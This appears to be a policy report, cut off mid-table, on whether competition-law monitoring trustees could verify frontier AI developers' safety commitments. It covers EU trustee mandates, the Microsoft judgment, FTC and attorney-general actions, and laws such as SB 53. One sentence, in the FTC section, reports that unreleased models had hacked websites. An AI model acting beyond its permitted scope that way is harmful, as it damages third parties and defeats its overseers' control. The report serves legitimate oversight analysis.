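# Monitoring trustees as a way to verify AI companies' safety commitments

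## What is a monitoring trustee, and what would one check at an AI company?

A monitoring trustee is an independent person or firm that checks whether a company keeps the promises it has made to a competition authority. The company pays the trustee, and the trustee answers to the authority. These promises are usually made to get a merger approved. If the authority expects the merger to harm competition, the companies might offer to sell a factory or open a network to rivals. The authority approves the merger on those terms, and the trustee checks over the next few months or years that the companies do what they offered.

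The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI developers) have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect them against theft and, in some cases, to halt development if their safeguards fall short. Outsiders have few ways of finding out whether a developer has kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information asymmetry in which the people who carry out a developer's safety policy know what happened, while customers, rival developers, governments and even the developer's own board may not. Competition authorities have the same problem with merging companies, and the European Commission has used trustees to deal with it since at least 2002.

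### Remedies and commitments

A remedy is a change that a company must make to resolve a competition concern. Structural remedies change what the company owns, most often through a divestiture, which is the sale of part of the business. Behavioural remedies change how the company acts, for instance by requiring it to keep its product working with rivals' products. A commitment is the company's promise to carry out the change. Lawyers who handle EU mergers use "remedy" and "commitment" as synonyms, according to the guide *Remedies in EU Merger Control*. But in cases about anticompetitive agreements or abuse of a dominant position, a remedy is an order that the European Commission imposes after finding a breach of the law, while a commitment is a promise that a company makes voluntarily to avoid such a finding.

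The European Commission usually deals with problematic mergers through remedies rather than prohibitions. Over three decades, it prohibited 30 mergers and made remedies binding in more than 450 cases, according to the same guide. Some of these remedies are large deals themselves. In 2018, for example, Bayer agreed to sell businesses worth 7.6 billion euros to win approval for its purchase of the seed company Monsanto.

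Merger commitments, like AI companies' pledges, begin as voluntary offers. The Commission cannot write its own conditions into an approval and can only accept or refuse what the companies offer. The difference is that once the Commission accepts an offer, it attaches the promises to its decision, and a company that breaks them risks fines or losing the approval.

A legally binding promise is of little use if nobody can tell when a company has broken it. The European Commission's *Commission notice on remedies acceptable under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008), its main guidance on such remedies, says that a completed sale needs no further monitoring. Other promises need effective monitoring, and without it the Commission would regard them as "mere declarations of intention". It may reject a remedy solely because nobody could monitor it properly. Most AI safety commitments concern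 future conduct, so they are the kind of promise for which the Commission insists on monitoring.

### Who pays, who instructs and who reports

The European Commission could in principle monitor commitments itself, but it says it cannot be involved day to day in overseeing how a company carries them out. A behavioural remedy can run for years, and the Commission's merger staff have new cases to decide. The Commission also concedes that only the merging companies have all the information needed to judge whether a proposed remedy will work. Someone therefore has to keep inspecting the company's records.

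The company proposes a trustee and signs a contract with it, called the mandate, which sets out the trustee's tasks, powers, pay and duties. The authority approves both the trustee and the contract. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1033/2008* (2008) also allows the Commission to appoint the trustee itself, and in either case puts the trustee under the Commission's supervision. The company pays the trustee, but the Commission may give the trustee any order it thinks necessary to secure compliance, while the company may give instructions only with the Commission's consent. The trustee reports to the Commission and is meant to serve as its "eyes and ears". The company cannot dismiss a trustee just because it dislikes the findings, since the trustee can be replaced only with the Commission's approval or at its request.

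According to *Remedies in EU Merger Control*, only a handful of people and firms work as monitoring trustees, some of which do nothing else while others belong to larger consulting, auditing, accounting or banking groups.

A monitoring trustee is easy to confuse with a divestiture trustee, which takes over the sale of a business if the merging companies fail to find a suitable buyer within the time allowed. The divestiture trustee then receives an exclusive and irrevocable mandate to sell the business by a deadline, at no minimum price. One firm may hold both posts, though the Commission considers investment banks particularly suited to selling and auditors or consultants to monitoring. An AI safety commitment normally involves no sale, so the divestiture trustee has little bearing here.

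A technical expert matters much more, because trustees are generalists. The Commission's guidance requires companies to let trustees appoint advisers where the task calls for it. The expert works for the trustee and supplies knowledge it lacks, such as how a piece of software behaves, but the trustee remains responsible for the report. At an AI company, the expert would probably do much of the work, because many of the disputed facts would concern what a model can do.

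### What AI companies have promised

A prospective trustee would find it more useful to sort AI safety commitments by who can hold the company to them than by their content. This gives four kinds of commitment.

Public pledges have the least legal force. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which grades all sixteen eventual signatories on their conduct, records that eight more joined that September and Apple in July 2024. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to publish policies on severe risks. According to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general-purpose AI*, they also agreed to support third-party model evaluations and external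 red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave.

The most recent pledge goes further on outside checking. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

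- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above.

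The third layer resembles a monitoring trustee, but under the fourth, the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, whereas a trustee would report to a public authority. The Accord also creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to laws that might follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The pledge also leaves signatories considerable room for interpretation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published about two weeks later, Anthropic described it as a pledge to "partner with" independent auditors or evaluators, and announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access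 close to that of employees.

The second kind is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, 2025) is typical. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold, such as the ability to give novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, until the company has sufficiently minimised the risk. Eight of the twelve frameworks also state conditions for halting development altogether.

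These documents are much more detailed than the pledges, so there would be something to check a company against. But the companies that wrote them can change them, and all twelve provide for updates. They also tend to be weak on outside scrutiny. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects the relevant clauses. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI for third-party evaluation "when available and feasible", so it would be hard to show that any of them had breached these clauses.

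A third kind of promise is one that a company negotiates with an authority, as companies do with competition commitments. The nearest AI example in these sources is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. Companies that choose to sign it agree, among other things, to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators carry out model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. The Code is only loosely similar to a merger commitment, because every signatory accepts the same text, whereas a merger commitment is an offer from particular companies to address a particular problem, and the authority accepts it only after judging it sufficient. A closer match would be a settlement in which one developer promised one regulator or attorney general specific safety measures.

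The last category is frameworks that the law requires a company to follow. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The developer still drafts the framework, but departing from it can now break the law as well as damage the developer's reputation. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that it also requires large developers to retain a third party each year to audit their compliance independently. Of the existing arrangements for AI companies described here, this audit is the closest to a trustee's task.

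A single promise can belong to more than one of these kinds. A developer may have pledged in Seoul to publish a framework, published its own, and then been required by California law to follow it. The consequences of ignoring the framework would change greatly, even though the wording about thresholds and safeguards might stay the same throughout.

### The question, and its nearest relatives

The question, then, is which of these commitments a monitoring trustee could check, with what powers, and how reliably.

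Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy, which is whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. A trustee in a merger case checks only compliance, because the Commission has already decided that the remedy will solve the problem if carried out. Nobody outside the company has to make that judgment about a voluntary safety framework. Meta's framework, for instance, commits the company to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the danger. A trustee might establish whether Meta stopped, but that would not show whether Meta set the threshold in the right place. Readers could easily mistake a favourable report on compliance for reassurance about adequacy.

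The trustee's powers include access to staff, records and models, and the authority to report to someone who can act on the findings. An unreliable trustee might clear a company that had broken its promise or accuse one that had kept it. In a merger case, the trustee can often verify compliance by confirming that a sale has closed. But to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, someone has to run tests and interpret them, and the answer may depend on how well they do it.

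Nobody appears to have published a proposal for competition-style monitoring trustees at AI companies, but several proposals are similar. The compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe are the closest in purpose, but they analyse reviews that a company commissions voluntarily. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Charnock and colleagues would place evaluators inside the developer continuously, and suggest that such teams could one day verify pacing commitments, which are promises to slow or limit development under stated conditions. The evaluators would take serious concerns to the board first, and to a government body if other mechanisms had failed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent foundation that would publish judgements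 on companies' answers about who controls their systems. The foundation would ask each company for a named person, a date, a number and evidence of a tested ability to stop, but would not evaluate models.

The most important feature of the trustee model to compare with these ideas is the authority behind the checker. In September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would host outside evaluators to verify that it was keeping its commitments. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. METR's skill and candour do not answer this objection, because it concerns who can end the arrangement. Under the Commission's rules, a merging company cannot remove its trustee on its own, whereas an AI company can dismiss an evaluator it has invited in unless a contract or law provides otherwise.

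## How is a trustee appointed, and what does it do?

A trusteeship begins within days of the merger decision and ends when the European Commission releases the trustee. The Commission's 2008 notice on remedies sets the policy, and two model texts provide the wording, one for the company's commitments and one for the trustee's mandate. The Commission's *EU Competition Law Rules Applicable to Merger Control* (2014) reprints the 5 December 2013 versions of both models.

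The Commission updated its model texts again in 2024. Consiliul Concurenței's *Tabel de concordanță* (2026), a comparison table by Moldova's competition authority, reproduces the update's explanatory note. The models are not legally binding, but under the new note a company that departs from their wording must justify the change and limit it to what is necessary.

The Commission wrote the models for divestitures, which are still the usual remedy. *Behavioral remedies remain out of fashion at EU merger watchdog* (Boyce, 2025) counts nine mergers that the Commission approved with commitments in 2025, all of which involved a sale of assets. The Commission gives much less guidance on promises about conduct, the kind that AI companies make. According to the 2008 notice, these promises vary too much for any general set of requirements. The new note adds only that the model mandate "may remain largely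 relevant" to them. Someone drafting a mandate for an AI company could therefore borrow the clauses on appointment, pay, access and reporting, but would have to write most of the trustee's tasks from scratch.

### Choosing the trustee

The company makes the first proposal, and under the 2013 model it has two weeks from the merger decision to give the Commission one or more names. The Consiliul Concurenței text shortens this to one week and requires at least three candidates. The company also sends the full terms of the proposed mandate and a work plan outline, so the Commission can judge the candidates and the terms together.

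The Commission can reject any candidate and can change the mandate. The company must appoint an approved candidate within a week of the approval, and can choose among them if the Commission approves several. If the Commission rejects everyone, the company has one week to offer at least two more names. If the Commission rejects those too, it nominates a trustee, whom the company must appoint.

The company has a strong reason to cooperate, because it promises not to complete the merger until the trustee is in place. Missing the deadline for proposing candidates is also a breach of the commitments. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* gives failure to appoint a trustee as an example of a breach that allows the Commission to revoke its approval. An AI developer that already sells its models has no merger to complete, so an authority would need some other way to make it appoint a trustee promptly.

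A trustee must be independent of the company, free of conflicts of interest and qualified for the particular case. The European Commission would consider auditing and consulting firms, as well as individuals who have worked in the industry if they have the resources for the job. Former AI researchers could therefore qualify, although the conflict-of-interest rules would have to address any shares they still held in a developer.

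### Conflicts of interest and pay

Before signing, the trustee discloses its current relationships with the merging companies and their affiliates. The disclosure also covers the named people who will do the work (the trustee team) and any partner firms in the same network. Under the European Commission's model mandate, none of them may then do any of the following during the trusteeship:

- work for the merging companies or sit on their boards, except as the mandate itself requires;
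- have assignments, business relationships or financial interests with them that might lead to a conflict of interest;
- accept any other work that could reasonably appear to impair the trustee's objectivity.

The second restriction has an exception for ordinary business relationships and investments that are material to neither side. Without this exception, a large consulting firm might never qualify, since it may have some dealings with almost any big company. The 2008 notice still excludes the company's own auditors and its investment advisers in the divestiture from serving as trustee. If a conflict arises later, the trustee must report it promptly to both the company and the Commission and resolve it immediately, or its mandate can end.

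For one year after the trusteeship ends, members of the trustee team need the Commission's approval before they provide services to the company. The Commission can extend this to three years in particular circumstances, such as when behavioural commitments last several years, so a trustee at an AI company might well face the longer period. The restriction does not apply to the rest of the firm, so colleagues who took no part in the trusteeship could work for the company as soon as it ended. During the trusteeship and for at least a year afterwards, the firm must also keep confidential information within the team, whose members may tell colleagues only general facts such as the appointment and the fees.

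The model mandate doesn't set the trustee's fee. The company and the trustee negotiate it, and the Commission approves it along with the rest of the contract. The fee must not impede the trustee's independence or effectiveness. The updated note also rules out capping the fee or basing it on large volume discounts. It gives no reasons, but a cap could lead a trustee to stop investigating when the money ran out, and a volume discount would suit a firm that expected repeated work from the same client.

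The company must also indemnify the trustee, which means it pays for legal claims arising from the trustee's work and cannot itself hold the trustee liable for that work. The protection does not cover wilful default, recklessness, gross negligence or bad faith. Without this protection, a company could threaten to sue the trustee over an unwelcome report.

### What the trustee does from day to day

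The mandate is a contract between the company and the trustee, but it also creates a relationship between them and the European Commission. The Commission's *Best Practice Guidelines*, which accompanied the first model texts in 2003, explain that this "is not a traditional trusteeship". The Commission can give the trustee orders on its own initiative or at the request of the trustee or the company.

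The trustee's first report gives a detailed plan for checking each obligation, and later reports revise the plan as needed. Suppose a company has promised to sell a factory. Until the sale closes, a hold-separate manager runs the factory independently of the company's other businesses, under the trustee's supervision. The trustee checks that the company is still funding the factory under its existing plans, encouraging key staff to stay and doing nothing to damage the factory's value. It oversees the division of shared assets and employees, and works to cut the factory's links to the company's central computer network so that the company cannot see a future competitor's confidential information. When the company proposes a buyer, the trustee has one week to give the Commission a reasoned opinion on whether that buyer is suitable and independent.

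Some of these powers go well beyond observation. If the business for sale is a separate legal company, the commitments may allow the trustee to vote the seller's shares and replace the directors the seller appointed. Under the 2008 notice, the trustee must also be able to remove a hold-separate manager who does not comply with the commitments. These powers would have little use at an AI company, because they exist to protect a business that is up for sale.

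On other matters, the trustee has no general power to give the company orders. It proposes measures to the company and sets a deadline, and if the company does not comply, it proposes measures to the Commission. Its influence therefore depends on an authority willing to act on the trustee's reports.

The trustee is also the contact point for outsiders, and the Commission publishes the trustee's contact details. If a buyer complains that the company is withholding information, the trustee discusses this with both sides and reports to the Commission. The latest model adds a formal procedure for disputes between seller and buyer. According to Forvis Mazars, a consulting firm that has served as a trustee in more than 100 cases, the trustee supervises this procedure. For promises about conduct, the Commission often requires fast-track arbitration as well as a trustee, so that other companies in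 the market can enforce the promises themselves. These arrangements rely on outsiders noticing a breach because it costs them money, but an AI company's customers would probably not notice if the company skipped a safety test.

### Access to records, staff and sites

The access clause in the European Commission's model gives the trustee "full and complete access" to the company's books, records, documents, managers and other staff, facilities, sites and technical information. The company must supply copies of any document on request, attend meetings and give the trustee one or more offices on its premises. The company's outside advisers must also cooperate.

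The main limit on the trustee's access is that it must be necessary for the trustee's duties. In a factory sale, the parties can usually agree on what that covers. But the clause does not specify who decides when they disagree, so the trustee would have to turn to the Commission, which supervises the relationship. The Commission can also give the company's confidential information to the trustee, which must protect it. The mandate's confidentiality clause cannot restrict what the trustee tells the Commission.

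The company pays for the trustee's advisers if their fees are reasonable. The model mentions corporate finance and legal advice, but the wording would also allow technical experts. The trustee needs the company's approval for each adviser, which the company may not unreasonably withhold or delay. If the company refuses, the Commission can approve the adviser anyway after hearing the company's objections. The Commission has also used this arrangement outside merger control. *Commission Decision (EU) 2015/218* (2014), on state aid to the Irish bank AIB, contains an almost identical clause.

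### Reports and suspected breaches

The trustee sends the Commission a written report within 15 days of the end of each month, unless they agree on a different schedule. Each report covers the trustee's own work, the company's compliance, any problems and the expected timetable. The Commission can also request a written or oral report at any time, and the trustee can provide one unprompted.

If the trustee concludes "on reasonable grounds" that the company is failing to comply, the trustee must promptly tell the Commission in writing, without waiting for the next monthly report. The trustee does not need proof, since the Commission decides whether a breach has occurred.

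The company receives a non-confidential copy of each written report when the Commission receives the full one. The copy leaves out information the company should not see, such as details of a potential buyer's bid. At an AI company, a similar rule could protect an employee who told the trustee about a skipped test. The model text gives the company no right to review a draft or remove findings before the Commission sees them. It also does not provide for publishing the reports, so outsiders may learn who the trustee is but not what it found.

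### Changing the promises and ending the job

A company cannot rewrite its commitments on its own. It may ask the Commission to extend a deadline or, in exceptional circumstances, to waive, modify or replace a commitment. The company must show good cause, and a report from the trustee must accompany the request. The commitment stays in force while the Commission considers the request. If an AI company could still change its own safety framework, it could remove a commitment just before breaking it, and a trustee could do little about it.

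Replacing the trustee requires good cause, such as a conflict of interest or a failure to do the work. The Commission may order a replacement itself after hearing both sides. The outgoing trustee may have to stay until it has handed everything over to a successor. A trustee also needs good cause to resign and must complete a handover. Changing a member of the trustee team requires approval from the Commission and the company.

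The trusteeship ends when the company has carried out all the commitments the trustee was monitoring and the Commission discharges the trustee in writing. The Commission can require the trustee's reappointment if it later appears that the company did not fully comply, and it can request information from the company for ten years after the decision. A divestiture has a clear end point when the business changes hands, but a promise to test every new model before release continues indefinitely unless the commitment sets an end date.

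### British and American versions

Trustees can start work earlier in Britain than in the EU. In the EU, companies generally may not complete a large merger until the European Commission has approved it. In Britain, they need not notify a merger in advance and may complete it before the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has finished investigating, or even started. The CMA can then order them to keep the two businesses apart and may require a trustee to check that they do. The CMA's *Interim measures in merger investigations* has a chapter on monitoring trustees and hold-separate managers. The CMA also uses trustees to oversee remedies after a decision. In both roles, much as in the EU, the company pays the trustee and the regulator approves the appointment. One formal difference is that the CMA can impose a remedy by order after an in-depth investigation, whereas the Commission depends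 on what the companies offer.

American authorities resolve most problematic mergers through settlements. *Remedies in EU Merger Control* distinguishes consent orders, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses, from consent decrees, which a court enters at the request of the Department of Justice. Either can provide for a monitor, the American counterpart of a trustee. Under the FTC's standard wording, the agency selects the monitor with the company's consent, which the company may not unreasonably withhold. This reverses the European procedure. As in Europe, the company pays the monitor. Under a consent decree, a judge can settle disputes and enforce the terms.

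A technical committee is a panel of experts that takes the place of a single monitor. The 2002 judgment in the American government's case against Microsoft created one with three members, all experts in software design and programming. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee could inspect Microsoft's source code, but nobody could use its findings as evidence in court to enforce the judgment, so the government had to prove any breach by other means. The European model mandate contains no such restriction, but a European trustee may have to hire the technical expertise that such a committee already has.

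### The mandate's terms at an AI company

The table lists the main terms of the European mandate and its accompanying commitments, along with the questions they would raise at a frontier AI company.

| Term in a merger case | Question at an AI company |
|---|---|
| The company proposes candidates and the Commission approves one. | Which authority would approve the trustee, and who could judge the candidates' technical skill? |
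| The merger cannot close until the trustee is in place. | What would the company have to postpone until it had appointed a trustee? |
| The trustee may have no conflicting work or financial interests, and its team faces limits on later work. | Would shares in a developer, earlier employment there or paid model testing disqualify a candidate? |
| Pay must not impede independence, and nobody may cap it. | Who would decide how much testing the company had to fund? |
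| A work plan states how the trustee will check each obligation. | Would checks take place before each release, or throughout training and internal use as well? |
| The trustee has access to all necessary technical information. | Does this include unreleased models, training records and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and who decides what is necessary? |
| The trustee may hire advisers at the company's expense. | Would outside experts run the model evaluations, or review tests that the company had run? |
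| Reports are due every month. | How often should the trustee report if a company can release a new model between two reports? |
| The trustee reports a suspected breach on reasonable grounds. | What counts as reasonable grounds when experts disagree about a test result? |
| The Commission gets the full report and the company a non-confidential copy. | Should the board, other governments or the public see the findings too? |
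| Outsiders can take complaints to the trustee. | Who outside the company could tell that it had broken a safety commitment? |
| Only the Commission can waive or change a commitment. | Who would have to agree before a developer changed its safety framework? |
| The Commission discharges the trustee once the company has carried out its commitments. | When would a promise about future models be complete? |

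## Who could make an AI company accept a trustee, and what would follow a breach?

A monitoring trustee can report a breach but cannot punish one, so it needs an authority behind it. To place a trustee at an AI company, the authority would need leverage to make the company accept one and a way to keep the company from backing out later. Merger control provides both, because the company offers its commitments to get a deal approved and cannot withdraw them afterwards. At an AI company, the pressure could come from a settlement with a regulator, a condition on a corporate restructuring or merger, or a statute. A company could also sign a contract with an evaluator without any authority behind it. The European Commission once ordered a company that had offered no commitments to accept a trustee, but it lost in court.

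### The Microsoft judgment of 2007

In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position. According to the official summary, *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007), Microsoft had refused to give rivals the technical information they needed to make server software that worked properly with Windows, and had tied its media player to Windows. The Commission fined Microsoft 497 million euros and ordered it to disclose the information and offer a version of Windows without the player.

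Checking the disclosures required technical skill, since someone had to compare Microsoft's documents with the source code of its products. The decision therefore gave Microsoft 30 days to propose a monitoring mechanism that included an independent trustee. If Microsoft sent no suitable proposal, it risked recurring penalty payments, and the Commission could impose a mechanism of its own. The judgment by the Court of First Instance (2007), now called the General Court, sets out what the Commission expected:

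- The Commission would appoint the trustee from a list of names that Microsoft submitted.
- The trustee would give opinions on Microsoft's compliance, either on its own initiative or when the Commission or another company asked.
- Microsoft would open its documents, premises, employees and source code to the trustee.
- Microsoft would pay all the costs, including the trustee's fee.

The Commission set up the mechanism in July 2005, while Microsoft's legal challenge was pending. The trustee, computer science professor Neil Barrett, hired two technical advisers, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *EC Eases Scrutiny in 2004 Microsoft Antitrust Case* (2009).

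On 17 September 2007 the court annulled the trustee provisions and dismissed the rest of Microsoft's case. It accepted, and Microsoft did not dispute, that the Commission may check whether a company is carrying out an order, may hire an outside expert, and may give that expert documents it has obtained through its own investigative powers. But the court found that the trustee's role went far beyond an expert's. The trustee was independent of the Commission as well as of Microsoft, and could demand documents and source code without going through the Commission. The role also had no end date, and Microsoft's duty to disclose information extended to future generations of its products.

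The regulation in force in 2004 gave only the Commission the power to investigate companies. The Commission could not delegate that power to a private person, so it could not require Microsoft to give a private person that power. This limit on delegation also protects companies, which can challenge the Commission's own demands and inspections in the EU courts. Microsoft had argued that it would lose such safeguards if the Commission delegated the power.

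The court also ruled that the Commission could not charge Microsoft for the Commission's own work of checking compliance, because nothing in the regulation allowed it. A company must pay for carrying out a remedy, which in Microsoft's case included preparing the technical documents. The court added that enforcement of the law should not depend on whether the company was willing or able to pay.

The Commission argued that the arrangement was consensual, because Microsoft could have proposed terms that let it refuse the trustee's requests. The court answered that a purely consensual mechanism would not have needed an order.

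This is why trustees are still used in cases where companies offer commitments. The company includes the trustee in its offer, then grants it access and agrees to pay it through its own contract, so the Commission delegates no powers. In *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, Tosini and Whelan (2025) summarise a study they co-wrote for the Commission of 108 non-cartel antitrust decisions from 2003 to 2022. Since the Microsoft case, the Commission has not used a trustee in any case where it imposed remedies. Where companies offered commitments, trustees served in about half of the cases that concerned only conduct and in all of the cases with structural remedies.

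The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4.3.2009* (2009) records that, after the judgment, the Commission repaid Microsoft's costs and kept the trustee on for a while with money from the EU budget. The Commission then abolished the post, partly because of EU procurement rules, and turned to outside experts on occasional contracts.

### A trustee for an unwilling AI company

The court was interpreting a single competition regulation, so its judgment does not settle what a regulator may do under another EU law, and it has no force outside the EU. But a European regulator that relied only on general powers of investigation to try to impose a trustee on an AI company would probably face the same objections. The company could argue that only the regulator may demand its training records, and that the regulator must pay for its own checks.

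The regulator could instead do what the Commission did after 2009. It would use its own powers to obtain test results or access to a model, then pass them to experts it had hired. The company could contest each demand in court, and the experts would answer to the regulator. But the regulator would have to pay the experts, and it would have no one working inside the company to notice things that nobody had thought to ask about.

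A legislature could remove the obstacle by writing the trustee into law. The gaps that the court found in the Commission's powers suggest what such a law should specify:

- whether an outsider may demand documents, source code and access to models directly from the company;
- whether the trustee may open inquiries on its own initiative;
- how the company can challenge a demand;
- how long the appointment lasts;
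- who pays.

Deciding how long a trustee should serve would be harder for AI companies than it was for Microsoft. The court objected to an open-ended trustee whose work extended to future products, but many AI safety commitments are about models that do not exist yet.

### Settlements with the FTC or state attorneys general

An American authority can get a company to accept a monitor by threatening to sue. If the company settles, it cannot later cancel the resulting order on its own.

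In 2026 the FTC took the first steps that could lead there. It began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. In some of the incidents behind the government's recent actions, unreleased models had hacked websites. Later in October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives,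 according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which could let it act against companies that break some voluntary safety promises. If a developer advertised that it tested every model for dangerous abilities and then skipped the tests, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers, even though no law required the tests. The argument would be weaker for promises that customers never saw or cared about, such as a rule on how staff may use an unreleased model. The investigation may also end without charges, which would leave the FTC with nothing to settle.

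State attorneys general have gone further and filed suits. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the group included eight states, and Florida had filed an earlier suit in June. A settlement could well include a monitor, but its tasks would probably be based on the complaints. The monitor might check age protections and warnings to users but have no authority over tests of whether OpenAI's models help with biological weapons, unless OpenAI agreed to that too.

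### OpenAI's promises to Delaware and California

The nearest AI equivalent to merger commitments came out of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business, the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan. OpenAI revised the plan to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for commitments from OpenAI.

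The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee keeps the power to halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company but can observe its board meetings. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

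The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains several terms that would suit a trustee's mandate:

- Senior members of the for-profit company meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed.
- The nonprofit gives advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority.
- It also gives at least 21 days' notice before consenting to certain major changes, such as a change in who controls the for-profit company.
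- The attorney general may hire experts to review those major changes, at the nonprofit's expense.
- A San Francisco court resolves disputes.
- The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's list provides for an outside monitor. OpenAI's nonprofit must pay for experts, but these experts review transactions, not models or safety tests. For everything else, the attorneys general depend largely on what OpenAI tells them in meetings and publishes in its annual reports. They can go to court over a breach, but only if they find out about it.

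Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee, calls the final terms a substantial improvement on the original plan but doubts that OpenAI's safety committee can do its job. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the for-profit company's board, and an unpublished document defines some of the committee's powers. The signatories think part-time directors would need full-time staff to oversee a company of thousands. They urge the attorneys general to require records, written at the time, of how the committee reached each important decision, rather than rely only on OpenAI's word.

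A trustee could check such records to confirm that the committee saw the test results before a release, had time to consider them and wrote down its reasons. It would have much more trouble telling whether the directors had disregarded shareholders' interests.

The attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to reorganise. A developer founded as an ordinary company would not need their agreement in the same way. Even at OpenAI, their best chance to ask for a trustee may have passed, although a future change of control would give them another.

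A merger could also lead to the appointment of a trustee, but a competition authority can only ask for commitments that address harm to competition. If a large technology company bought an AI developer, a trustee might check that rivals could still buy access to the developer's models, but it would have no reason to check whether the models were safe.

### Laws that make safety frameworks binding

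A statute can cover every large developer at once, without their consent. California's SB 53, already in force, requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Fines under the RAISE Act also reach $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at close to $20 billion a year, which is more than $1 million every half hour.

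Gallagher draws on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, and finds that current laws include no independent check on whether a company followed its framework. Illinois's audit requirement does not start until 2028. California could add a trustee to its law, SB 53, with few changes, because the law lets each company decide what its framework contains.

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without committing the company to particular safeguards at each level. A trustee appointed under SB 53 would have to judge the company against this framework, and could accurately report full compliance even if the company ignored its more demanding voluntary promises. Higher fines would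 not help, because the company would not have broken the law.

Federal legislation could also replace the state laws. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the main requirements of these laws nationally and then override the laws themselves. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses the proposal clause by clause. It would add yearly outside audits and a mandatory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed evaluation. Khan worries most that Congress could cancel the state laws years before the federal system worked. A trustee could then lose any powers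 that came from a state law.

### What a breach would cost the company

The table compares what might happen if a trustee, or an evaluator in a similar role, reported that an AI company had broken a commitment.

| Source of the trustee's authority | Who could act on the report | Likely consequences | Can the company end the arrangement alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with an evaluator | The evaluator, within the terms of the contract | Bad publicity, the evaluator's resignation, perhaps a claim for damages | Usually |
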